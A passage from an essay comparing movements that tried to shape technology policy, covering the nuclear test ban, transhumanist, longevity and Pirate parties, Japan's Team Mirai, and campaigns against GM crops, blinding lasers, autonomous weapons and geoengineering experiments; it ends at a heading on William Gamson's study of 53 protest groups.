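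Wiesner's testimony carries some weight, because politicians usually have reasons to deny that protesters influenced them. David Meyer warns that interviews and memoirs are poor evidence of a movement's influence for that reason. But Wiesner also favoured a test ban and may have been generous to people who agreed with him.

Other historians start from the superpowers' interests. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the treaty as part of a wider European settlement in which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would obstruct China's bomb programme. On this view, the missile crisis gave both leaders a strong reason to reach some agreement, and a test ban was the easiest to reach. The dates partly support this view. The movement was large and active in 1961 and 1962, yet both governments resumed testing, and more nuclear tests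 took place in 1962 than in any other year. An agreement came within ten months of the crisis, after five years of negotiation had failed to produce one.

The Cuban missile crisis can't explain why testing was suspended in 1958, four years earlier, when fallout was already a public issue around the world. It also can't explain why the American and Soviet governments had a draft test ban to return to in 1963. They had spent years negotiating about tests because people objected to fallout and each side wanted to look like the one trying to stop it. Most likely, the campaign helped to put a test ban on the agenda and keep it there, while the crisis and the leaders' own interests determined when they signed.

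The terms of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty are less helpful as evidence of whether protest influenced it. The treaty banned the tests that spread fallout and allowed underground tests, which mostly did not, as a government would do to satisfy worried parents. But atmospheric tests were also the easiest to detect from abroad, so the American and Soviet governments, which distrusted each other, might have agreed to the same terms without any protests.

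The Senate approved the test ban treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September 1963. The treaty met the demand that had brought most people into the campaign, and once fallout was no longer a concern, SANE found it much harder to interest them in the weapons themselves. Testing continued underground, and David Meyer notes that the number of tests rose after ratification. He thinks the treaty helped to protect the arms race from its opponents, but he still counts it among the movement's modest victories. *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024) likewise counts the partial gains of later nuclear protest as modest victories.

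## Transhumanists, longevity parties, Pirates and Team Mirai, 1973 to 2026

The campaigners against nuclear tests pressed governments from outside, but some people who expected technology to change human life founded political parties. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities, have set up parties in many countries. Longevity parties campaign only for research against ageing. No party of either kind has won a seat in a national parliament, but the Pirate parties and Japan's Team Mirai have, by campaigning on technologies that voters already used.

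### From Up-Wingers to the Immortality Bus

The Iranian-American writer F. M. Esfandiary, who later renamed himself FM-2030, published *Up-Wingers* in 1973. He argued that left and right disagreed about how to manage scarcity and death, and that an "up-wing" politics should try to end them. His new name reflected his hope of reaching his hundredth birthday in 2030, but he died in 2000. He founded no party, and for 40 years neither did his successors. Twyman's *Political Transhumanism and the Transhumanist Party* describes a movement that often preferred technical solutions to political ones and whose members shared no common political outlook.

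Zoltan Istvan, a journalist and novelist, founded the American Transhumanist Party in October 2014 and announced that he would run for president. His first aim, as quoted in Scientific American's *Turned off by Trump and Clinton*, was to give scientists the resources to "overcome human death and aging within 15-20 years", or between 2029 and 2034. His 20-point platform also included a basic income and moving money from the military to science and medicine. In late 2015 he drove a coffin-shaped bus across the country and delivered a "Transhumanist Bill of Rights" to the Capitol.

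The bus got him a lot of press coverage, but he was not on the ballot in any state, and officials recorded 95 write-in votes for him. He then tried other parties. As a Libertarian he won 14,462 votes in the 2018 primary for governor of California, according to Ballotpedia's *Zoltan Istvan*. That was 0.2 per cent of the vote, but about 150 times his presidential total, mostly because his name was printed on the ballot. He sought the Republican presidential nomination in 2020, and in 2025 he entered the next race for governor of California as a Democrat. On his campaign website, Zoltan Istvan 2026, he promised that a basic income would reduce crime and homelessness. He withdrew in February 2026, before the primary, because he was not competitive.

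The party he left had 1,000 members in July 2018, of whom 704 could vote in the United States. Its presidential candidates in 2020 and 2024 did not get on the ballot anywhere. By April 2026 it had endorsed five candidates for that year's elections, its largest slate. Independent Political Report's *United States Transhumanist Party Endorses Candidates in Arizona, Wisconsin* shows how little these endorsements required. One of the two newest candidates was a Green, and the other an independent who had failed to collect enough signatures and was running as a write-in. Forty-three members voted on whether to endorse the Green.

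Sister parties multiplied quickly. Twyman (2015), in *The Transhumanist Party Wants You!*, counted groups working towards parties in seven European countries, plus one in Australia. Two weeks earlier, the American party had been the only one. BioEdge later quoted a claim of almost 25 parties on five continents, though many were probably little more than a web page and a few enthusiasts. About half a dozen people created the British party, but it did register with the Electoral Commission.

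### Parties against ageing

Russian activists, including Mikhail Batin and Maria Konovalenko, announced a Longevity Party in Moscow in July 2012. Russia had just cut the number of members a party needed from 40,000 to 500, but the Longevity Party was not among the 14 on the ballot at the 2016 parliamentary election.

The German longevity party has lasted longer, and it is a better test because Germany has proportional representation. The biochemist Felix Werth leads the party, which dates from 2015 and has 348 members. Its only policy is to support research to reverse ageing. Its best results have been 0.5 per cent in a few state elections. The figures below, from the Bundestag's *Wahlergebnisse nach Parteien* (2025), compare its federal election results with those of the German Pirates.

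| Election | Pirate votes | Pirate share | States with a Pirate list | Longevity votes | Longevity share | States with a longevity list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 847,870 | 2.0% | 15 | – | – | – |
| 2013 | 959,177 | 2.2% | 16 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 173,476 | 0.4% | 11 | 23,404 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 2021 | 169,923 | 0.4% | 14 | 49,349 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 2025 | 13,800 | 0.0% | 3 | 303 | 0.0% | 1 |

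The longevity party fell to 303 votes in 2025 mostly because it failed to get on the ballot outside Bremen, the smallest state. Those votes were roughly 0.1 per cent of the total there.

The party's European election results are easier to compare, because it ran nationwide in both 2019 and 2024. It won 70,869 votes in 2019 as the Party for Health Research. In 2022 it renamed itself the Party for Biomedical Rejuvenation Research, which described its aim more accurately, and in 2024 it won 18,935 votes. Other things also changed between the two elections, including the competition, but a loss of almost three-quarters suggests that many of its earlier voters wanted health research and were not particularly interested in ending ageing. Campaigners for cancer and stem-cell research had avoided this problem by asking for money to treat named diseases.

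### Twyman's case for starting early

Amon Twyman, a cognitive scientist and the British party's first leader, gave the fullest argument for founding these parties even though they had almost no chance of winning. He thought opponents such as religious lobbyists could obstruct the technologies transhumanists wanted, and that no organisation united transhumanists against such opponents. He also thought a party that tried to reconcile every faction first would never start, so he wanted it to act at once and stay open to anyone who accepted the movement's central idea, that people can and should improve the human condition through technology.

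Twyman also disagreed with transhumanists who expected a technological singularity, a sudden transformation driven by machine intelligence, to make politics irrelevant by about 2045. He argued that nobody could be sure it would come, and that human choices might determine whether it was good or bad. Political work would do no harm if a good outcome was inevitable, and might be essential if it was not. He compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet.

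The wager leaves out the time and money that political work takes, which the same people could spend on research or lobbying. It also leaves out the risk that an eccentric party might make the cause look ridiculous. Twyman seems to have seen this risk, since he publicly distanced the British party from Istvan's campaign in October 2015. The wager therefore supports some kind of political action, but it can't show that people should form a party.

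Twyman thought the parties' direct influence might well prove negligible. He planned in terms of 25 years of sustained work, after which, if enough went well, the movement might have the influence to bring about serious change through various channels. He thought parties had the best prospects under proportional representation, as in Germany, and that in Britain it could easily take 25 years to become even the third party. He called attempts in the United States and Russia "little more than publicity drives", though he thought publicity worth having.

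Just over 12 years after Istvan founded the American party, the transhumanist parties still have negligible direct influence. Twyman's 25-year forecast runs until about 2040, so it is too early for a final verdict. But he made it conditional on "consistent and effective effort" throughout, and that effort has already stopped in Britain. In Germany, where he saw the best prospects, a party with closely related aims has won about one vote in a thousand.

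He also wrote that because technological progress was accelerating, the party's futuristic concerns might become ordinary politics much sooner than expected and catch established politicians off guard, giving a prepared party an unprecedented opportunity. Artificial intelligence did become ordinary politics, well within his 25 years. The American party had a platform, a chairman and a presidential candidate who campaigned on AI in 2024, but it was not on any ballot. This counts against the argument for preparing early, at least for a small party under plurality voting.

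### Allies in other parties

An early commenter on Twyman's 2015 appeal asked whether transhumanists had founded any organisation just to lobby, which might be more effective than a party and would better suit such a diverse movement. Twyman largely agreed. He saw think tanks as a complement to the party and expected them to produce gains in the short and medium term that the party was highly unlikely to achieve. One of his examples was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Before it closed in 2024, its researchers helped persuade governments to take risks from AI seriously, and no transhumanist party can claim comparable influence.

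David Wood, who helped found the British party and later led it, spent nearly nine years trying to educate existing politicians while building a rival to their parties. In *Cutting back, in order to move forward better* (2023), he announced that he was closing and deregistering the party, by then called Future Surge. He had considered running for mayor of London in 2024, but decided it would cost too much and require skills he lacked. He also accepted that under plurality voting a pressure group does better by finding allies in existing parties. Its members would not have to agree on policies for every subject and could concentrate on the ideas they shared.

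A survey that Wood reported in 2019 shows how hard those other subjects were to avoid. The party asked for opinions on 16 goals it had proposed for Britain in 2035. The most popular was a zero-waste economy, which 84 per cent of respondents approved as it stood and which the Greens were already offering. Free cryonic suspension on the National Health Service (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them) tied for last with 32 per cent, even though the respondents were interested enough to fill in a transhumanist party's survey.

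Istvan's career and Wood's decision support the same conclusion, as does Giuseppe Vatinno, an Italian transhumanist who entered parliament in 2012 for an existing anti-corruption party. But working through existing parties has had mixed results. Istvan won more votes when he ran as a Libertarian, a Republican and a Democrat, though he still did not come close to office.

### The Pirates' rise and fall

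Rick Falkvinge founded the Swedish Pirate Party in January 2006 to legalise file-sharing, abolish patents and protect privacy. Millions of Europeans were already copying music and films online, often illegally, so many voters already knew the technology. The party won 0.6 per cent of the vote in that year's general election. In April 2009 a Stockholm court sentenced four men behind The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, to a year in prison each. Party membership rose from about 15,000 to more than 40,000 within weeks, and in June the party took 7.1 per cent of the Swedish vote for the European Parliament. That gave it one seat, and it gained a second when a new treaty enlarged Sweden's delegation.

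The verdict was a trigger event, and the party clearly benefited from having organised for three years before it. It already had a name, a leader and a place on the ballot, while a group founded after the verdict would have had seven weeks to prepare for the election.

Its success did not last. The party won 0.65 per cent of the vote in the Swedish general election of September 2010, and in 2014 it lost both its European seats. People often use European elections to send a message, but a general election decides who governs, and the Pirates had offered to support either side in exchange for their own programme. Voters who also cared about taxes or schools therefore had little to guide them. Legal streaming services such as Spotify were also making file-sharing less important. The Pirates did contribute to one lasting result, the European Parliament's rejection of ACTA, an international anti-counterfeiting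 treaty, in July 2012. Large street protests, especially in Poland, probably did more to defeat it than the two Swedish members did.

The German party followed a similar course. It won 2 per cent in the 2009 federal election after campaigning against a law to block websites, and 8.9 per cent in Berlin in September 2011. It had nominated only 15 candidates for the city's parliament, and all of them won seats. Within eight months it had entered three more state parliaments and was polling above 10 per cent nationally.

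By then many Pirate voters wanted a new kind of politics as much as they wanted copyright reform. The party let any member who turned up vote at its conferences, instead of electing delegates, and expected its leaders to work unpaid. Members argued publicly online, and the party was slow to agree on economic or foreign policy. This openness had been part of its appeal, but it left the party poorly equipped to operate with 45 state legislators.

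In June 2013, three months before the federal election, Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American and British surveillance of the internet. The revelations should have helped the Pirates, a party devoted to online privacy, but it won just 2.2 per cent of the vote. In Berlin's 2016 election the party fell to 1.7 per cent and lost every seat. Alternative for Germany, a new right-wing party, won 25 seats there and gave protest voters who had backed the Pirates in 2011 another option.

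Pirates lasted longer where they took up issues besides the internet. In Iceland, where the banks had collapsed in 2008, they campaigned for a new constitution and against corruption, and won 14.5 per cent of the vote and ten seats in 2016. They stayed in parliament for 11 years before losing all their seats in 2024. The Czech Pirates also campaigned against corruption, won 10.8 per cent in 2017, supplied a mayor of Prague and joined the national government in 2021. They left it in 2024, after the prime minister dismissed their leader over a botched system for digital building permits. Their list, which included some Greens, still won 18 of the 200 seats in the next year's election. Luxembourg's Pirates have held a few seats since 2018.

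### Team Mirai

Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer and science fiction writer, came fifth in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, with about 150,000 votes. He put his manifesto on a site where programmers share code, so anyone could propose changes, and an AI version of him answered voters' questions around the clock. In May 2025 he founded Team Mirai ("Team Future"). Two months later it won 2.6 per cent of the national list vote and a seat for Anno in the upper house.

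That result also qualified Team Mirai for the public subsidies available to Japanese parties with a seat and 2 per cent of the vote. It spent some of its subsidy on a team of engineers who build software to make politics more transparent. In parliament it decided its position bill by bill. In December 2025 it voted for the government's supplementary budget after the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) agreed to policies on digitising public services.

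In the lower-house election of February 2026, Team Mirai promoted government chatbots and self-driving buses, as The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026) reported. While its rivals promised to cut the consumption tax, the party wanted to keep the tax and reduce social insurance contributions instead. It hoped for five seats and won 11, with 3.97 million votes, or 6.9 per cent according to Asia Times (2026).

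Team Mirai got two of its 11 seats because the LDP could not fill them. So many LDP candidates won their districts that the party ran out of names on its regional lists, and Asia News Network's *Japan’s ruling party cedes 14 Lower House seats to other parties* explains that election law gave the unfilled seats to other parties. Without those two seats, Team Mirai would still have won almost double its target.

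The seats have brought little power so far. In Jiji Press' *Team Mirai to Mull Joining Govt if Requested* (2026), Anno said he would consider entering the ruling coalition but acknowledged that the LDP, with more than two-thirds of the lower house, had little reason to make concessions.

Team Mirai is only partly a case of organising before the technology arrives. Anno told an interviewer in July 2026 that the AI revolution was at its very beginning and could match or exceed the Industrial Revolution, according to News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*. FM-2030 had made claims on a similar scale. But millions of Japanese people had already used a chatbot when Anno asked for votes, and improving a tax office or bus service did not depend on his forecast coming true.

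### Voting rules, issues and organisation

The voting system explains much of the difference between these parties. All 11 of Team Mirai's seats came from the proportional lists, according to Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026). With 6.9 per cent of the vote, it won about 6 per cent of the 176 list seats and none of the 289 districts. The Pirates' seats in Brussels and Berlin also depended on proportional rules. With the same support in Britain or the United States, Team Mirai would probably have won no seats.

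Its opponents can also change those rules. Japan Today's *Japan parliament cuts to disproportionately hit female lawmakers* describes a bill that could remove 45 proportional seats, about a quarter of the total. Team Mirai has won only proportional seats. In October the LDP revised its plan and gained the backing of the Democratic Party for the People, according to *DPFP OKs LDP's Revised Lower House Seats Cut Plan* (2026).

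But proportional representation doesn't win seats for a party with hardly any voters. Germany's European elections have no minimum share of the vote, and in 2019 about 0.7 per cent was enough for a seat. The longevity party won 0.19 per cent. The voting system also doesn't explain why the Swedish Pirates fell from 7.1 to 0.65 per cent in 15 months, since Sweden uses proportional rules for both European and national elections.

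Whether voters already felt the issue explains more of the gap in votes. File-sharers could imagine themselves in court, and people who used chatbots could judge whether the tax office might need one. Everyone ages, but few people blame politicians for it, and the German longevity party did better when its name suggested ordinary medicine. The Snowden affair is hard to fit with this explanation, because it made online privacy front-page news for months without helping the German Pirates. Voters can care about an issue and still not trust a particular party with it. Some Team Mirai voters may have chosen it for its position on tax, in which case its success is weaker evidence that AI wins votes than it seems.

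Organisation matters most once a party has some support. The longevity party was organised well enough to run in six German states and has kept going for over a decade, but this did not create support where there was none. The German Pirates had support and wasted it, while the Czech Pirates found new issues and survived a spell in government. Team Mirai looks better run than the German Pirates, with a clear leader, paid engineers and a willingness to make deals. But commentators also admired the Pirates' methods while the party was winning, so this judgement may partly reflect hindsight.

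The three explanations apply at different stages. A party wins votes with an issue that voters feel affects them, and proportional rules turn those votes into seats. Whether it keeps the seats at the next election depends on its organisation. The transhumanist parties in Britain and America had neither such an issue nor proportional rules, so they are a poor test of whether better organising would have helped. The Berlin Pirates lost all 15 of their seats the first time they defended them, and Team Mirai has yet to defend its 11.

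## Campaigns to stop a technology before it spreads, 1980s to 2026

Team Mirai needed nearly four million votes to win its 11 seats, but a few dozen activists with an open letter can sometimes stop a technology if they can reach someone with the power to block it. Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, blinding laser weapons and solar geoengineering experiments won much of what they wanted before the technology had spread. The campaign against autonomous weapons is losing despite support from more than 150 governments.

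### The first critics of genetic engineering

Two Californian biologists developed recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms, in 1973. Within about a year, scientists and residents in several American cities were organising public debates about its dangers, and a few years later the activists Jeremy Rifkin and Ted Howard published a widely read book attacking it. Schurman and Munro's *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (2006) traces the movement against GM food to this small American circle of activists and academics, whereas popular accounts usually describe it as a European reaction to the food scares of the 1990s.

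By most measures the circle of gene-splicing critics failed. For two decades it had no mass membership, powerful allies or lasting political victories, and it was always short of money. But its members had time to study who would own the new organisms and how the law was changing to allow it, and they turned a vague unease into specific grievances. Schurman and Munro conclude that without this work there would have been no movement in the 1990s.

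The German Greens also started early, questioning biotechnology in the 1980s, when most of the public had barely heard of it. *From Streets to Suites* found that German opposition weakened the executives who championed biotechnology inside drug companies, divided the firms' leaders and made investment look riskier, so some firms moved money away from projects at home. Hoechst applied in 1984 to make insulin with engineered bacteria in Frankfurt, but did not start production until 1998.

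By 1996 European opponents of GM crops could also use a 1990 directive that required companies to get approval for each crop before selling it. The directive let any member government provisionally ban an approved crop that it had reason to think was dangerous.

### Mad cows, soya and a cloned sheep

In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Later that year American GM soya began to arrive in European ports mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

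BSE and Dolly were unrelated to GM crops, but BSE had made Europeans distrust official promises about food. Campaigners could point out that officials were now making similar promises about GM soya. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece.

The protests were small, but newspapers covered them. Activists blocked ships, occupied Monsanto's offices in superhero costumes and stripped at the World Food Summit. Others destroyed crops in test fields, often in secret, to make trials too expensive. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops they no longer expected to sell.

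### Supermarkets and five governments

Friends of the Earth leafleted shoppers and pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped them in March 1998, and other large European supermarkets and food manufacturers followed in the spring of 1999. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argues that the structure of the industry was a primary reason for the movement's success. In Britain a few chains sold most of the groceries, competed for the same shoppers and put their own names on much of the food. GM ingredients gave those shoppers almost no benefit, so a chain gave up little by dropping them and took a risk if it was the last to do so. Shoppers' choices also affected Monsanto, which sold seed to farmers, because the farmers needed buyers for their crops.

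Some European governments also began to restrict GM crops. In 1997 Austria and Luxembourg used the 1990 directive to ban a GM maize that the European Commission had just approved. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up new approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Approval by ministers then required 62 of the member governments' 87 votes, so these five countries could block it with their 30. Green parties were in government in France and Italy, as well as in Germany.

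The Commission could legally approve crops when ministers were deadlocked, as it had with the maize, but it held back after the uproar over that decision. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004, a de facto moratorium that no law declared.

*Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* called the outcome "a rare achievement" that depended on peculiar circumstances, and predicted that changes in world farm markets would make it harder to sustain. The effect on European farming has lasted anyway. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on roughly 100,000 hectares, while American farmers grew them on more than 70 million. But Europe kept importing large amounts of GM soya as animal feed, which shoppers rarely saw.

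Schurman and Munro's claim that the movement needed its early thinkers is hard to test, because every European country that had the food scares also had critics who were already prepared. A group founded in the spring of 1996 could have exploited the distrust that followed BSE, but it would not have had a six-year-old approval law to use or a decade of contacts in Green parties that were about to enter government. Early organising probably made the most difference to the law and these contacts, although the Commission and industry had their own reasons for wanting common European rules in 1990.

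### The weak result in the United States

The movement against GM crops began in the United States and did worst there. By 2000 American farmers were planting GM varieties on more than half of their soya land. In 1986 the federal government had decided that existing laws were enough to regulate biotechnology, so opponents had no new approval vote to block. The country also had no BSE crisis in the 1990s, and thousands of farmers soon had a stake in the new seeds.

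From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, American regulators were stricter than European ones about several kinds of hazard, so the common explanation that Europeans are more cautious about technology can't be complete.

American activists did have some successes. They found StarLink, a GM maize not approved for people to eat, in the food supply, which led to recalls costing millions of dollars. Schurman and Munro also credit the wider movement with helping bring about rules requiring farmers to plant refuges of ordinary crops beside insect-resistant ones, so that insects develop resistance more slowly. Congress required labels on GM food in 2016, but let companies use a code that shoppers have to scan.

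Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops affected American companies more than anything activists achieved in the United States. *Fighting for the Future of Food*, by Schurman and Munro, describes how some of the world's largest firms reduced their investment in agriculture in the late 1990s, concentrated on a few crops, or sold their farming divisions.

### Did the movement block useful crops?

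Many scientists think the movement against GM crops should not have succeeded. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. In 2014 the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by an average of 22 per cent and cut pesticide use by 37 per cent, with larger gains in poor countries. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe food shortage, partly because it feared losing its exports to Europe.

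The usual example is the campaign against Golden Rice, which scientists announced in 2000. They engineered it to contain a source of vitamin A because a lack of the vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. The Philippines approved commercial growing only in 2021, and a court there stopped it in 2024 after Greenpeace and local farmers' groups sued.

Defenders of the movement reply that protest was only one cause of the delay. The first version of Golden Rice contained too little beta-carotene, and breeders then had trouble matching the yields of the varieties farmers already grew. They also point out that most of the crops Europe refused resisted weedkillers or insects, and were designed for large farms in rich countries. And many objections concerned patents and corporate control of seed, so evidence that the food is safe to eat does not answer them.

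The reply is convincing about what Europeans lost at home, mostly slightly cheaper animal feed and farming, but weaker on poor countries. European activists had little to lose from stopping a crop intended for malnourished children elsewhere, and those children's parents had no say in a British supermarket's policy. The movement also shows the danger of Collingridge's dilemma for early campaigners. Its members chose their position in the 1970s and 1980s, before anyone had eaten the food, and most kept it after the evidence on safety was available.

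### The ban on blinding lasers

The campaign against blinding lasers had no trigger event, because no army was known to have blinded soldiers with lasers on a large scale. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross held four meetings of lawyers, eye doctors and military experts between 1989 and 1991, and published their findings in 1993.

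Governments met in Vienna in September 1995 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. They had called the conference mainly because of landmines, but opponents of blinding lasers used it to seek a ban. Their coalition by then included Sweden, the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and associations of blinded veterans. In May Human Rights Watch had revealed that the United States was developing several lasers that could blind people. The Pentagon had resisted a ban but changed its position shortly before the conference. On 13 October the governments adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser it had been about to buy.

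Armies stopped opposing the protocol on blinding laser weapons partly because it took little from them. It bans only laser weapons designed to permanently blind the naked eye or eyes with ordinary glasses. Armies kept the lasers they relied on to measure distances, guide bombs and disable enemy sensors, and the protocol does not cover blindness that these cause by accident. Temporary dazzling also remained legal.

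American officers also had reason to fear blinding lasers. The weapons could be small and cheap, and a Chinese company was already advertising one in 1995, so American soldiers and pilots were likely to become victims. Officers had many other ways to kill or wound an enemy, and none of those would leave their own side with large numbers of blind young veterans.

If the ban had waited for the next review conference, in 2001, the US Army would probably have had its rifle lasers by then, and other armies would have wanted them. Armies might also have lost interest in blinding lasers even without a ban. After nine years of preparation, diplomats had a definition and a draft to discuss when they happened to be meeting.

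### Killer robots

Campaigners took the laser ban as a model when they launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. They wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, before anyone used them. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, had grown to more than 270 organisations in over 70 countries by October 2025, according to its own statement to the United Nations (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

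Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014, and the campaign later took the issue to the UN General Assembly too. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). A second resolution passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, by Human Rights Watch's count. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with the United States, which had supported the earlier resolutions, voting against. The most recent count is 163 states in support, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

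These resolutions are not binding. They show that by 2023 the campaign had persuaded nearly every government that was open to persuasion, and that three more years of work hardly changed the total. The campaign made more progress on what governments were prepared to do. At an expert meeting in early 2026, the number of states willing to start negotiating from an existing draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70 in a week, according to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation.

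The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a treaty on AI weapons by 2026, and the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that November was the obvious place to begin one. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft would have had governments "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

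Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports describe the same result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that nations agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States as the opponents.

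By 2026 armies had started using autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) acknowledges. The extent of their use is less clear. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes their growing deployment in several wars, particularly of drones, but most military drones still have a human pilot. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some instances but were not yet widespread.

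The war in Ukraine strengthened the military case for autonomous weapons. Both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is more likely to hit something. Such weapons hardly existed in 2013, when campaigners were asking governments to give them up. Some governments would now lose an advantage in a war they are fighting if they agreed. The campaign has therefore changed its demand, and seeks a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

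Autonomy is also harder to define than a blinding laser. A human-piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the same machine with different software, so inspectors could learn little by looking at it, and an army could switch between the two during a battle.

Løvold thinks supporters will now have to seek a treaty outside the CCW, as the opponents of landmines did after 1995. More than enough governments support one. But a treaty without Russia, the United States or Israel could influence those countries only through stigma.

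### Two cancelled experiments

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to cool it, most often by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Supporters think it could limit the damage from climate change relatively cheaply. Opponents fear that it would affect the weather unpredictably, and that governments might do less to cut emissions if they expected a technical remedy, a problem economists call moral hazard. Campaigners stopped, or helped to stop, the two best-known plans for outdoor experiments, neither of which would have had a cooling effect.

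The British project, SPICE, announced in September 2011 that it would test a delivery system by pumping water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre above the ground. On 26 September its organisers postponed the test to allow more consultation. Later the same day the ETC Group, a small organisation that campaigns on new technologies, published an open letter against the "Trojan Hose", and more than 50 groups eventually signed it. SPICE cancelled the test the next spring.

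The letter came too late to have caused the postponement, though the organisers had postponed partly to head off such opposition. People involved in the project had also applied for a patent on a similar balloon. Harrison (2023) notes in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that the lead scientist, Matthew Watson, gave this conflict of interest as the reason for cancelling. Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist who wrote a book about the project, also played down the role of public pressure.

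Protest had a clearer effect on SCoPEx, a Harvard project funded by foundations and billionaires, including Bill Gates. In 2021 its researchers planned to fly a balloon from northern Sweden to test their equipment, without releasing any particles. That February the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups sent a letter demanding that the researchers cancel the flight. About a month later Harvard's advisory committee put it on hold. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

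Harrison, who was looking for precedents for a pause in AI development, gives protest more credit for stopping SCoPEx than for stopping SPICE. He spent only a few hours on each case, but the dates support his view. SCoPEx gave the press a simple story of an indigenous people standing up to a rich American university.

The objectors were few, but most belonged to organisations that had existed for decades. The Saami Council dates from 1956. The ETC Group grew out of one of the small North American organisations that had criticised seed patents and biotechnology in the 1980s, so part of the network behind the anti-GM movement could still be used against a different technology 25 years later.

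The objectors to solar geoengineering also faced unusually weak resistance. No company was selling the technology, no army wanted it, and no member of the public would miss it. A university depends on its reputation and can drop one experiment with little harm. The objectors did not have to persuade a government, because a research team or its advisers could make the decision. Postponing an experiment also served the objectors almost as well as cancelling it.

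Supporters of the research object that nobody can learn whether geoengineering is dangerous if campaigners prevent even harmless tests. Collingridge would probably have had some sympathy, since a decision to fly a balloon carrying water is about as easy to correct as a decision can be. The ETC Group used its slogan to argue that the hose was the first step towards a commitment that would become hard to reverse, which Collingridge also worried about.

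The victories over universities did not stop others from pursuing geoengineering. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons in Mexico that carried less than ten grams of sulphur each, and an independent British researcher flew similar balloons in secret. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023. In 2025 a British government research agency, ARIA, announced about £57 million for geoengineering research, including small outdoor experiments. Public pressure may be less effective against a government agency or a company with investors than against Harvard.

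### Why three campaigns won and one did not

All four campaigns had an existing network, so that can't explain the difference in their results. The American critics of GM crops had the oldest network and got a poor result, and Stop Killer Robots has a far larger organisation than the people who stopped SCoPEx. Early organising seems to have helped only where other conditions were favourable.

Comparing blinding lasers with autonomous weapons comes closest to isolating one of those conditions, weak demand, because both campaigns sought a ban from the same treaty body under the same consensus rule. The major armies didn't need blinding lasers, but some now think they need autonomous drones. Weak demand also helped the opponents of geoengineering. Demand for GM seed was stronger, and the business was worth $2.3 billion a year by 1999, but the supermarkets that dropped GM food had no share in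 those profits and their customers saw no benefit. The movement faced many more opponents in the United States, where farmers had adopted the seeds quickly.

A campaign's chances also depend on what happens if nobody reaches a decision. European companies could not sell a new GM crop without approval, so five governments could block one by refusing to agree. The Harvard balloon could not fly without its advisers' support. Autonomous weapons are legal unless governments ban them, so requiring consensus in a single forum lets Russia block the ban that the campaign wants. Opponents of a technology therefore gain a great deal from a law requiring approval in advance, such as the one Europe had for GM crops from 1990. They are more likely to get such a law while the technology has few users to object.

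## What comparisons across many movements have found

Comparing two campaigns, such as those against blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, can't show how often early organising works. William Gamson came closer to measuring how often American protest in general succeeds. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he took a random sample of 53 groups, many of them trade unions, that had challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945, and traced what happened to each. Because he chose the groups without regard to their outcomes, his results suffer much less from survivorship bias than a collection of famous cases does, though a group still had to leave some trace in the historical record to be included.

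### Gamson's 53 groups

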